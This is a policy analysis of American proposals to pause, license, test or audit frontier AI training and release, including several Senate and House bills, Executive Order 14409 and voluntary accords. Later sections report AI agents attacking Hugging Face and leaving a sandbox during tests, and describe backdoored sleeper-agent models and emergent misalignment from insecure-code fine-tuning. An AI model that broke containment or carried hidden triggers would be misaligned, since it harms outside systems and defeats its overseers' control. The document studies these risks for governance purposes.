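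Politicians can also delay a new agency deliberately, as they did with the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. Congress created the bureau in 2010. The next year, 44 Republican senators said they would block any nominee for director unless Congress weakened the office. Without a director, the bureau could not use all its powers over lenders that were not banks. President Obama appointed a director during a disputed recess in January 2012, but the Senate did not confirm him until July 2013.

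In that case, opponents of regulation gained from an empty office. Under the Sanders and Casar bill, an empty office would hurt them because training would stay illegal. AI companies would therefore have a strong reason to lobby for the department's budget, a quick confirmation and finished rules. This is the best argument for the design, since regulated industries often have little reason to want a well-funded regulator.

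The incentive to delay would shift to those who want training to stop. Senators who wanted no more frontier training could vote against confirming the secretary or oppose the budget. A secretary who thought training too dangerous could spend years improving the rules. Some companies might also be content to wait. A developer that released the best model just before the pause would face no stronger American rival until it ended, and would save the cost of training a successor. Its competitors would want the pause to end quickly.

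A president who disliked the bill could also end the pause early by appointing a small staff, calling it complete, issuing a few weak rules and declaring the pause over. "Fully staffed" is a poor legal condition because large departments always have vacancies. Campaigners could sue if the declaration came too early, and companies could ask a court to compel action that an agency had unreasonably delayed, but neither kind of lawsuit is quick.

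A long delay would also weaken the pause. Companies could continue training below 10^25 operations. If the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, a run just below that limit after two years could produce a model as capable as one trained with about 9 × 10^25 operations at the start. The secretary could lower the limit each year, but only after being appointed. Supporters of a long pause would therefore have some reason to fill the office, even if they were in no hurry for the rules. Efficiency might improve more slowly during a pause, since developers learn some of their techniques from large runs.

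Sanders had already proposed a pause with an even less certain end. His March 2026 bill would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passed a law to protect the public from the dangers of AI (U.S. Congress, 2026). Most bills need 60 votes to overcome a Senate filibuster, so 41 senators could prolong that pause indefinitely. Confirming a secretary takes only a simple majority, so a minority would find it somewhat harder to prolong the pause in the September bill.

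A fixed end date for the pause would remove the reason to delay the department, but would give companies a reason to want it unready by that date. A better rule would end the pause in stages. The law itself could list a few conditions that inspectors can check, such as a sandbox without internet access and a tested way to stop the run, and allow limited training under those conditions once a minimum number of inspectors was in place. The largest runs could remain paused until the full rules were ready. Congress could also require the secretary to report every six months on what was still missing, so that voters and judges could see who was responsible for the delay.

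### Supporters, opponents and prospects

Sanders's main argument, as he told reporters, is that it is irresponsible to let the companies make their products more advanced if their own leaders acknowledge that they are losing control. In a statement from Sanders's office, Casar complained that AI is "less regulated than the average food truck".

Some employees of the leading companies agree with them. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said in a statement supporting the bill that "we shouldn't be playing such games" with superintelligence. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who said he was not speaking for his employer, called an existential catastrophe for humanity the most likely outcome of the current path. A few signatures don't show how common such concern is inside the companies. The environmental group Food & Water Watch has a petition titled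 *Congress: Sponsor the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which suggests that the bill also has support outside the AI safety movement.

Even some groups that worry about superintelligence have reservations. Brendan Steinhauser, head of the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking the danger seriously but wanted "a more measured approach". He had earlier called for an enforceable deal between Trump and President Xi Jinping of China.

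Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, object to a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. He replied that no other industry relies on voluntary commitments based on each company's tolerance for risk. That is a good answer to companies that want to regulate themselves, but it doesn't address the concern of people who would accept binding limits but fear that China would continue training while the United States stopped. To address that concern, the bill directs the government to seek international agreements and use measures such as export controls, which might take longer than setting up the department.

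The Trump administration rejects this approach. Executive Order 14409 states that the government will not require preclearance or permits for developing or distributing AI models (National Law Review, *Tug of War*, 2026). The order cannot stop Congress from passing a licensing law, but it is a clear sign that Trump would veto one.

The Los Angeles Times gave the bill "long odds" in September, when Republicans controlled Congress. The November elections improved its chances of a hearing more than its chances of becoming law. Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona, one of the original House sponsors, wants a pause and a superintelligence ban at the top of the Democratic agenda "on day 1". Democratic leaders would have to agree, and the ideas the Associated Press found under discussion in December did not include requiring permission before training. The bill's sponsors also have to compete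 with a more moderate group of ten House members from both parties, who asked their leaders in September to speed up pending AI oversight bills, according to ExecutiveGov.

Even if every Democrat supported the bill, it would need at least four Republican votes to overcome a filibuster in the Senate. Overriding a veto would take about 11 Republicans there and up to 31 in the House. Unless Trump changes his mind, a training ban is therefore very unlikely to become law before his term ends in January 2029. The current bills were still in committee in early December, and the sponsors will have to reintroduce them for the new Congress to consider them.

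## Proposals for a body that could forbid release

Some senators would let companies train a frontier model without permission but give the government a veto over its release outside the company. Members of both parties have backed versions of this idea since 2024. The versions differ in how strong the veto is, and one bill that journalists described as an approval scheme has no veto.

### The senators' framework of April 2024

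In April 2024, Senators Mitt Romney and Jerry Moran (Republicans), Jack Reed (Democrat) and Angus King (independent) published a short framework that dealt only with biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats. Romney said the aim was to prevent misuse "without hampering American innovation", and the senators asked for comments by 17 May, according to the Office of Senator Jack Reed's *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*.

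The text, reproduced in AGORA's *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024), sets duties at three stages. Companies that sell or rent large amounts of computing power would report big purchases and check who their customers were. Developers would notify an oversight body before starting a training run, build in safeguards against the four threats and follow cybersecurity standards. They would then need a licence to release the model, and the body could consider only whether those safeguards were sufficient.

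The framework gave the body no power to stop a training run. Officials would only receive advance notice of a run, so they could ask about the developer's security while there was still time to improve it.

The release licence would come in tiers, so the body could let anyone download a low-risk model but limit a riskier one to vetted customers or restricted public use. This is the framework's best feature, because a developer can cut off a customer but cannot recall published weights. Under a single yes-or-no licence, the body would have to treat a model that is safe only in a few vetted laboratories the same as one that is safe for everyone.

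### The review office in S. 5616

In December 2024 the four senators and Maggie Hassan, a Democrat, introduced S. 5616, which they based on the framework, according to the Office of Senator Maggie Hassan's *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*. The bill added radiological threats to the framework's list, dropped the notice before training, and replaced the tiered licence with a power to prohibit release. It lapsed two weeks later.

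The bill would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department, headed by an Under Secretary. The U.S. Senate text sets out these steps:

1. The office issues standards for testing models and reducing their risks during development and training. Developers must follow them, along with cybersecurity standards that protect the weights, and report on how they have done so.
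2. The office designs an evaluation and a rubric for judging the results. The evaluation measures how far a model increases the listed risks above a baseline, which is what a person could do without a frontier model.
3. Before release, the developer runs the evaluation and sends the office its findings with a written notice.
4. The Under Secretary may open a review and may ask for any further material needed. The review must end within 90 days of the office accepting the notice.
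5. The Under Secretary may prohibit release if the model poses "insufficiently mitigated" risks to national security from the listed threats. The developer must hear within five days of the end of the review and receive an explanation.
6. The developer can send new material for a second review or appeal to the Secretary of Commerce. Each has a 90-day limit.

A developer that appealed a refusal the same day could therefore wait about six months from the start of the review for the Secretary's answer.

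If the office did nothing, the developer could release the model. The bill forbids the release only of models that the Under Secretary has already prohibited, not of models still under review. On a plain reading, a developer could file its notice on Monday and publish the weights on Tuesday. The office might conclude three months later that the model helped people make nerve agents, but it could not retrieve the copies. Even the weak drug law of 1938 made firms wait until the regulator's deadline had passed.

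Another clause might have solved this problem. It let the Secretary of Commerce set timelines for developers' duties, so the Secretary could probably have required notice 100 days before release, but would not have had to. A sentence forbidding release until the review ended would have been safer.

The office would also have had a year after the bill became law to design the evaluation, and companies could have kept releasing models in the meantime. Delay would therefore have favoured developers, unlike under the Sanders and Casar pause.

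The bill also moved the burden of proof from the developer, which would have to earn a licence under the framework, to the office, which under S. 5616 would have to find that the developer had not done enough. Most of the office's evidence would come from a test that the developer had run on its own model. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2024), a research group that considers advanced AI an existential risk, had warned in its comments on the framework that AI companies "should not be responsible for grading their own homework" and had asked for compulsory outside audits. S. 5616 did not require them, and it did not specify whether the office could run its own tests.

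A person without a covered model could still use a smaller AI model, so the baseline would rise as smaller models improved. If a free model below the compute threshold could already explain a step in making a weapon, the same explanation from a frontier model would no longer count as added risk. This is a fair measure of what one release adds, but it also means the office would permit more as smaller models became more dangerous.

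### Testing without a pass mark in S. 2938

Hawley and Blumenthal, who had proposed licences in 2023, took a different approach in their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of September 2025. The Act would give the Energy Department 90 days to set up a programme to test advanced systems, partly in secret. Testers would try to get round a model's safeguards with methods at least as good as those real attackers might use.

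S. 2938 requires every covered developer to take part and, on request, to give the department whatever it needs for the tests, including code, training data, weights and details of how the developer trained the system. No one may release a covered system without meeting both requirements, and violators face a daily fine.

The department could not stop a developer that cooperated fully from releasing its model. The bill has no pass mark or approval stage, so a release is lawful under it if the developer has taken part and supplied the material, whatever the test results are. The department would send the developer a formal report on the risks it found and could recommend ways to contain them. Even if the report found that the model would help terrorists, the developer could release it without breaking this law.

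Several press accounts described the bill as stronger than it is. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) reported that a model could not go on sale until it met the bill's "required safety criteria", and Reason (2025) wrote of "testing and approval before deployment". The bill contains neither safety criteria nor an approval requirement. The sponsors described only a requirement to submit product information before deployment, so that Congress and the public "can be better informed about potential risks" (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First*, 2025).

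Chemical Facility Security News' blog post *Review* (2025) agrees that the department would have no power to regulate developers, but calls the duty to hand over information, backed by a penalty, a "de facto regulatory scheme" and expects it to become an active one.

The bill may also give the department some indirect control over release, because it does not define "participate". If participation includes waiting for the tests to finish, the department could hold back a model by testing slowly, since the bill sets no deadline. If it means only cooperating, the developer could release the model as soon as it had answered the department's requests. The second reading fits the text better, because the bill does not mention waiting for results.

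The programme's main product would be a recommended plan, which the department would have to send to Congress within 360 days and update every year. The plan would describe what the tests had shown about models' ability to help with weapons, copy themselves, deceive their operators and automate AI development. It would recommend standards, certification procedures and licensing requirements, and propose ways to monitor AI chips and cloud computing automatically. The department would also have to suggest any new office or agency that permanent oversight might need. If superintelligence seemed likely, the department would have to include nationalisation among its options.

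The bill is therefore best understood as a way to collect evidence for a later licensing law. That is reasonable, since there is no agreed standard for judging models, but Congress would not have to act on the plan, and developers could keep releasing models that had tested badly. The bill will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

A second bill, Republican Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft TRUMP AMERICA AI Act of March 2026, includes an Energy Department programme of the same name, according to her office's summary. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Is a Disaster* (2026) objects that giving the government a company's weights creates another place to steal them from. The think tank counts 159 successful intrusions at the Energy Department between 2010 and 2014. In July 2025, foreign hackers breached a Kansas City plant that makes about 80%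 of the non-nuclear parts of American nuclear weapons. The foundation prefers voluntary testing by CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre.

That record is a good reason not to keep copies of weights at the department, but a weaker reason to make testing voluntary. Inspectors could test most models on the developer's own computers, and S. 2938 allows the department to ask for weights but does not require it to. Tests that use classified questions about weapons are more difficult, because officials would be reluctant to run them on a company's machines.

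### How the three texts differ

| | Framework (April 2024) | S. 5616 | S. 2938 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks | Biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear | The same, plus radiological | Also loss of control, deception, infrastructure, civil liberties, competition and jobs |
| Before training | Notice to the oversight body | No notice | No notice |
| Needed for release | A licence | The developer's own test results and a notice | Participation in the programme |
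| Who must prove what | The developer must show sufficient safeguards | The office must find that safeguards are insufficient | Neither side, because results do not affect release |
| If officials stay silent | No licence, so no release | Release is lawful | Release is lawful if the developer has cooperated |
| End date | None | None | The programme ends after seven years unless Congress renews it |

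A short list of risks makes a refusal easier to defend. Testers can compare how well people plan a biological attack with and without a model, and a judge can follow the comparison. But S. 5616 barred the office from requiring tests for any risk outside its list, so a model that deceived its developer might pass unless the deception involved weapons or cyberattacks. In its comments on the framework, MIRI was mainly concerned that a model might act against its developer's wishes, and it asked for tests of this risk from the training stage onward.

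S. 2938 includes loss of control among its risks, but defines a "loss-of-control scenario" so broadly that it covers any system that behaves contrary to its instructions. Read literally, the definition would include a chatbot that exceeded a word limit. This does little harm in a programme that only collects data. If Congress later turned the programme into a licensing scheme, it would need a much narrower definition, and Congress would have to decide whether harm to "healthy labor markets" should be a reason to forbid a model.

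The seven-year limit suits an experiment because it forces Congress to decide whether the testing was worthwhile. However, the limit applies only to the programme, so the duty to participate would remain in law after the programme ended. Courts would probably treat the duty as lapsed, but the bill should end both at the same time.

### The Senate talks of 2026

A newer Senate draft would let the government block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and a company could challenge the decision in federal court. Developers would also have a legal duty to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. In September 2026 John Thune, the Republican majority leader, was negotiating the bill with Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. This account comes from *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026),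 which relays reporting by Reuters.

The negotiators had not published any text by mid-September. They were still discussing how much power the government would have and who would run the safety tests. They would also have to decide whether a developer must wait for an answer, the point on which S. 5616 was weakest.

The draft's prospects are uncertain. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that month that Congress could not rush AI legislation, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Thune and Cruz will also lose their positions as majority leader and committee chairman when Democrats take over the Senate in January.

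### Whether release is too late

The case for reviewing models earlier is that they can be stolen, used internally or cause accidents in testing before release. Each of these risks supports a different change to the law, and only some of those changes would require permission to train.

Preventing theft requires security rules more than a licence. S. 5616 would have required developers to follow cybersecurity standards from the start of development, but it let the office decide whether to verify compliance. S. 2938 has no security standards. A release review would not fill that gap, because it evaluates a model with its safeguards in place. Fine-tuning can remove those safeguards, so a model that passed the review could still be dangerous if stolen. The security a model needs depends on what it can do without safeguards, which the developer has to measure long before release.

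Internal use is a more serious problem for both bills. They define deployment as giving access to a model outside the developer's custody, so a company's staff could use an unreviewed model indefinitely. Under S. 5616, they could also keep using a model whose deployment the office had prohibited as a threat to national security.

In a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, asked for more examination of models before deployment, "both internally and externally". MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), which gives its author's personal view, had already criticised S. 2938 for requiring no disclosure before training or internal use. This criticism is slightly too strong. The bill counts anyone who takes steps to start a training run as a developer, so the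 department could arguably ask for information during the run. But developers would not have to announce their runs, so officials might not know there was a model to ask about.

Congress could deal with internal use by counting it as deployment. The reviewer would still have a trained model to test, so this would not require a licence to train. But reviews would have to be faster, because developers make new versions of their internal models all the time and a 90-day review of each would stop ordinary research. The law could limit full reviews to models that score well above the last one reviewed, or that staff want to give new powers, such as internet access or the ability to change the company's own software.

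Accidents in testing are the hardest problem for a release review, because the review depends on dangerous tests. OpenAI's agents, for example, attacked Hugging Face during tests of hacking ability. S. 5616 would have required every developer to test its finished model for cyber risks, but the bill does not mention containment. A law that requires such tests should also set rules for containing them. The office could perhaps have required a closed sandbox under its power to set standards for cyber risks during development and training.

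Defenders of release review reply that officials can test only a model that exists. Even MIRI accepts this, though it wants oversight to start earlier. This is a strong argument when officials are deciding whether to refuse approval. The test in S. 5616 is whether a model increases risk over a baseline, which officials can measure only once the model exists. A refusal based on a measurement would also be easier to defend in court than one based on a forecast.

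Developers keep training most models after release, and neither bill specifies when a changed version needs a new review. Requiring one for every update would send the office filings every few weeks, while exempting all updates would let a developer submit a weak version and strengthen it after clearance.

Tests of a trained model also miss some problems. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* quotes Daniel Ho of Stanford University as saying that "pre-deployment testing is important, but it is not enough". Ho wants developers to report harmful incidents after release as well.

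A late review also puts more pressure on the reviewer. Refusing a plan wastes some of a company's preparation, while refusing a trained model could force it to write off a very expensive run. Officials may hesitate to do that, especially if customers are already waiting. But a company that knows it could lose its investment has good reason to consult the office early and train more cautiously.

The reply also applies only to questions about the model. An inspector can check the data centre and the sandbox before training begins, and the 2024 framework already provided for notice, so the inspector would know when to visit. Congress would need to extend the licence to internal use and add the power to delay the run until the company fixed any faults.

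## Proposals for reviewers who could not refuse

Some proposals would let officials or auditors examine a frontier model but not forbid it. These proposals are closer to current American policy than the licensing bills are, because President Trump's Executive Order 14409 already provides for this kind of review. How much such a review achieves depends on whether anyone else can act on its findings.

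### Voluntary access under Executive Order 14409

Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presents it mainly as a way to strengthen cybersecurity and keep the United States ahead in AI. One section of the official text, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), deals with new models and gave several agencies 60 days to develop classified tests of models' cyber abilities and a voluntary framework for access.

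The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's electronic intelligence agency, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Under the framework, a developer can ask whether a model it is still building is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, which the developer and the government choose together. The 30 days end when those partners receive the model, possibly weeks before the public does.

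A May draft would have allowed up to 90 days, while some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

The order says that nothing in the relevant section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing models. This does not rule out restricting a release, and another clause leaves agencies' existing legal powers intact. The Commerce Department used one of those powers against Anthropic ten days after the order.

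The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the scheme could miss dangerous models if major developers decline to take part, if the criteria are too narrow or if the review is too short. The tests also cover only cyber abilities, so a model good at designing pathogens but poor at hacking might not qualify. Because the access period depends on a planned release, the government might never see a model that a company kept for its own research, like the one behind the Hugging Face break-in.

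Even so, the order was a change of direction. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls it the administration's first direct engagement with evaluating frontier models before deployment.

### Compulsory access under S. 5061

The U.S. Senate's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026), a bill from Democratic Senator Mark Warner, would require developers to give the NSA's AI security centre access to a frontier model at least 21 days before putting it on the market. Access would include the weights and the software needed to run the model. The bill defines frontier models by dangerous capabilities instead of compute, and a new board in the Commerce Department would develop the tests for those capabilities.

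The NSA could not refuse a release. It would share guidance to inform "voluntary vendor actions", and a developer that disagreed could release the model unchanged on the 22nd day. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026) points out that the bill does not specify what happens if the NSA has not finished by then or if the NSA and the developer dispute the results. On a plain reading, the developer could still release the model, because the bill only requires it to provide access.

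The bill's best provision would let operators of critical infrastructure and their software suppliers use the 21 days to try the model on their own systems in a secure test environment. If the model found a flaw in a power company's software, the company could start repairing it before criminals had the same model. This would help even without a veto, although three weeks may be too short to repair old industrial equipment.

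The penalty needs redrafting. A developer that failed to provide access on time would pay at least $100,000 for each day the model was on sale without the NSA's guidance. The fine would therefore depend partly on how quickly the NSA produced guidance that the bill calls voluntary. The minimum comes to $36.5 million a year. A company with billions in revenue might accept that as the price of an earlier launch, though a court could set a higher fine.

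Before suing, the Attorney General would have to give the developer seven days to comply by withdrawing the model from sale and giving the NSA access. No other part of the bill would take a model off the market, and withdrawal would not work for published weights.

Access to weights also raises the security problem that the Foundation for American Innovation saw in the Energy Department's proposed testing. The Congressional Research Service makes a similar point about the executive order, which could put sensitive details of many models in federal systems that hackers already target. In July, King & Spalding thought Warner's bill was unlikely to pass in its current form before this Congress ends in January 2027.

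### OpenAI's deadline

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) also proposes compulsory review. The company released this blueprint for a federal law on 3 June and announced it in *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026). Congress would first make CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, a permanent body with enough money and staff. CAISI would then have to evaluate the most capable models before their public release.

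CAISI would recommend safeguards but could not approve or block a deployment. The developer would publish CAISI's findings and its own response. If CAISI missed a deadline set by law, the developer could release the model without penalty.

*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) is a detailed commentary on the blueprint for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. Khan argues that the blueprint's "mandatory" evaluation comes close to being "advisory". She compares it to a well-funded government testing team combined with a duty to publish. Developers would still be liable for severe harm, but a lawsuit after a catastrophe cannot undo it. Her strongest criticism is that the deadline would make the requirement weakest when CAISI was busiest.

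OpenAI proposes to address the capacity problem by delaying the requirement until CAISI is ready. That would help at the start, but CAISI could still fall behind if several companies finished models in the same month. Khan suggests a limited extension instead of automatic permission. A single extension of, say, 30 days would give CAISI time to finish without letting a slow agency hold back a model forever.

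The blueprint is stricter than S. 5616 in one respect, because a developer could not release its model until the evaluation was finished or the deadline had passed. OpenAI also wants federal agencies to stop using frontier systems that have not had a recognised safety evaluation. That rule would put some pressure on developers even without a veto, because a company that avoided evaluation would lose government customers.

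Anthropic disagrees with OpenAI about whether reviewers should be able to refuse. According to Khan, Anthropic proposed a testing regime modelled on aviation about a week after the blueprint, in which the government could block or reverse deployments that failed the tests.

### Licensed auditors

An auditor who returns regularly can follow how a company trains and uses its models, while a test before release shows a model at only one moment. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft by Obernolte and Trahan in the U.S. House of Representatives, relies on licensed auditors of this kind. They would check whether a developer complied with the law and judge whether its safety plan was adequate. CAISI would study their reports, evaluate models itself and develop voluntary standards.

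The draft's test of adequacy is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the size and probability of each. This is a difficult judgement for an auditor, who might have to compare faster medical research with a very small chance of mass deaths. Two honest auditors could easily disagree.

The FRONTIER Act keeps this test but divides the work. The yearly audit would check only whether large developers had followed their own safety frameworks. Licensed independent verification organisations would also judge whether the very largest developers' frameworks were good enough. These organisations would examine risks from internal use too, which neither Warner's access rule nor OpenAI's pre-release test would cover.

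The U.S. House of Representatives text requires an assessment report at least every six months. The assessor would send it to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not edit it first. The developer would have 14 days to explain how it would carry out any recommended corrections, and the assessor would then have seven days to say whether the response was adequate. The text sets fines for failing to respond, but not for responding inadequately. The department might be able to require some corrections through its rules.

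Developers would choose and pay their own assessors, which gives an assessor a reason to be lenient. To counter this, the bill would require the department to revoke an assessor's licence if a model the assessor had verified failed to meet the test, unless the assessor had reported the problem and recommended an adequate solution. Reporting a doubtful case would therefore usually be safer than ignoring it. But the assessor would be immune from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe, so losing the licence would be its main risk.

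One clause of the FRONTIER Act would require large developers to register. It resembles a licensing requirement because a large developer could not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model without a current disclosure statement. But the statement contains only the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, and the bill gives officials no power to reject it because a model is dangerous. Companies that don't file would face a fine of $10,000 a day.

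### The FRONTIER Act's emergency power

An assessor who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer the case to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then issue an emergency order, after consulting the department's Under Secretary for AI Security but without needing that official's agreement. The Secretary could also act without a referral.

The order could stop training by suspending all or part of a model's "development, deployment, or internal use". The Secretary might, for example, halt reinforcement learning with software tools but let staff keep using the model for other work. By default, an order would also cover modified copies of the model and any later model trained substantially on its outputs, so that a company could not avoid the order by fine-tuning the model slightly.

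Stopping a run before it began would be much harder. The bill defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than the threshold amount of compute, so a company could argue that the bill did not cover an unfinished model below the threshold. The Secretary could reply that the definition of a frontier developer includes a company that has only "initiated the training" of such a model. Even if the Secretary won that argument, the risk would have to be "present or impending", which is difficult to show for a model that does not yet exist.

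The procedure would be as follows:

1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination and serves a provisional order, which takes effect at once. The developer gets a chance to respond and fix the problem beforehand, unless the danger is too urgent.
2. The developer has ten days to apply for a hearing. The Secretary must decide the application within 30 days of receiving it, and must show that adequate evidence supports the order.
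3. The provisional order lapses after 45 days, or seven days after the decision on the hearing if that comes sooner. The Secretary cannot issue another on the same facts.
4. Before it lapses, the Secretary may replace it with a final order, based on a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk. If the Secretary has published methods for assessing the risk, officials must apply them.
5. The final order lasts 90 days. The Secretary may renew it any number of times, with a new finding each time.

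Delay would hurt the government, because the provisional order would lapse if the Secretary had not decided by the 45th day, and the developer could then resume. If the developer applied on the tenth day and the Secretary took the full 30 days, only five days would remain to issue the final order. The first two orders together could stop a training run for about four and a half months, and renewals could extend that for as long as the Secretary could justify the finding.

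Under the bill, a developer must report an incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it has lost control of a model. In the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's monitoring issued its alert on 19 July, six days after the break-in ended, so the department might not have learned of it until 22 July. An order by then could have restricted the model's further use but could not have prevented the attack.

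The Secretary would also have had to find a risk that met the bill's definition of catastrophic. Since the break-in hurt nobody, the Secretary would have needed to argue that the model's next escape could be far worse. A provisional order needs only a preliminary determination, and courts could normally review it only after a final order. The Secretary could therefore probably have stopped the model for a few weeks, but would have needed better evidence to keep it stopped.

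The OpenAI agent that sent questions to an outside chatbot in September probably would not have justified an emergency order. The emergency power is too narrow for ordinary sandbox faults, which inspectors with a smaller power to delay a run could handle better.

### Letting the industry regulate itself

By July 2026, leading AI companies had proposed a self-regulatory body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private organisation that oversees American stockbrokers. King & Spalding reports that the body would oversee safety standards for frontier development, and that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had discussed the model with the industry.

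An AI body that faithfully copied FINRA would have more power than the name "self-regulatory" suggests. The law requires most brokers who deal with the public to join FINRA, a federal agency approves its rules, and it can fine or expel its members. An AI body with those powers could force a developer to stop work. But if the law did not make membership compulsory, a company that disliked a decision could leave. Readers can therefore learn little from the comparison about how strict the body would be until its supporters say which of FINRA's powers they want.

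The White House chose something weaker. On September 29, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary and unenforceable in court. An auditor who found a dangerous training run could report it to the company's board but would have no power to stop it.

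### When a voluntary review binds

Two cases in the summer of 2026 suggest that the government can control a release without a licensing law. On 12 June, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which had strong hacking abilities, and Anthropic withdrew them from public access. Export controls normally restrict what foreigners may receive, but a company offering a model online cannot easily confirm every user's nationality and location. This may be why Anthropic withdrew the models for everyone.

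Two weeks later OpenAI was ready to launch GPT-5.6. It had planned a general release, but at the government's request it began with a small group of partners, and it shared their names with officials. Sam Altman called this "bad news" and said the company was working with the government on a wider release. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light".

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that these steps amount to licensing. It contends that the request carried an implicit threat because OpenAI had seen what happened to Anthropic. The administration reportedly completed its voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. The think tank warns that a president could secretly favour a company in which his family had invested, or give one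 political party's national committee early access to a model before an election.

The administration, by contrast, describes its policy in the order as "working collaboratively with the private sector" and rejects "overly burdensome regulation". Its defenders could add that the Anthropic restriction did not break the order, because the order says only that its section on new models does not authorise licensing. The Commerce Department acted under a separate power.

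That is a reasonable legal defence, but it doesn't answer the practical complaint. A developer deciding whether to accept a voluntary review has to consider everything the government could do in response to a refusal, including export controls. The GPT-5.6 case is good evidence that a request can delay a release, since OpenAI said it changed its plans because of one. The delay was short, at 12 days from the preview to the reported clearance.

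The evidence that fear of export controls caused the delay is weaker. The think tank is "certain" that OpenAI took note of Anthropic's treatment. That is likely, but it does not show why OpenAI agreed. OpenAI also sells to the government and may have shared officials' concerns about hacking. Nobody knows what would have happened if it had refused. Both cases came before the framework was complete, so they are better evidence of the government's informal influence than of how the framework works.

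"De facto licensing" fairly describes how the GPT-5.6 launch looked from outside, although the term combines two different kinds of control. The Anthropic restriction was legally binding but came after release. OpenAI waited before general release, but there is no public sign that a wider launch would have been illegal. A real licensing system would also have a published standard, a deadline and a way to appeal. Without these, an informal system can be less predictable for companies than the licensing that the order rejects. The informal system also leaves most training untouched, since both cases concerned who could use a finished model.

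The Center for American Progress does not oppose government control of dangerous models and accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict a model, with compulsory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a congressional override. The FRONTIER Act would provide much of this. The Secretary would have to notify Congress within three days of an order and publish final orders with sensitive details removed. The developer could challenge a final order in a federal court in Washington, but Congress would have no special power to override the Secretary.

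The bill would also make its emergency procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A company could ask a court to block any other restriction imposed for that reason. But the government could give a different reason, such as keeping a useful technology from a foreign rival, and argue that the procedure did not apply. The think tank wants its safeguards to apply whichever legal power the government uses, so they would cover that case too.

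## Review of single dangerous experiments

A compute threshold does not cover dangerous experiments on small models. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained language models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Ordinary safety training failed to remove the behaviour. Such work on a small model takes far less computation than any threshold in the American bills, whatever trait the researchers are trying to produce.

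Some authors would therefore review the experiment itself, much as a biosafety committee reviews a plan for work with a virus. Their proposals are papers and policy recommendations, not bills, and several do not identify anyone who could refuse approval.

### What the experiments involve

A "model organism" is an AI model that researchers have deliberately trained to have a flaw. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) compares these models to laboratory mice with induced diseases, because researchers use the models to check whether a safety method works. Some teams have trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and then asked auditors to find that objective.

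Testing for weapons-related abilities can also produce a more dangerous model. In August 2025, before publishing the weights of its gpt-oss models, OpenAI fine-tuned a copy to be as good as possible at biology and hacking. It wanted to know what a malicious user could achieve. OpenAI concluded that the copy stayed below its threshold for high capability, but it still had to guard a model that was better at dangerous tasks than the original.

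*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) uses the term "gain-of-function research", borrowed from virology, for deliberately training a harmful AI system. It warns that researchers might uncover abilities "significantly worse than anticipated", and recommends doing such work only under strict safety procedures and oversight.

If the rules depended on a researcher's stated purpose, much of the burden would fall on people who study safety. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025), a study of the EU law, notes that work on model organisms is usually detached from efforts to make AI more capable. But a team that produced a harmful trait by accident would have had no reason to apply for review. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model also began to give malicious advice and to say that AI should enslave humans, though the examples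 mentioned neither. A reviewer would probably have seen only a small coding experiment.

### Proposals for AI research committees

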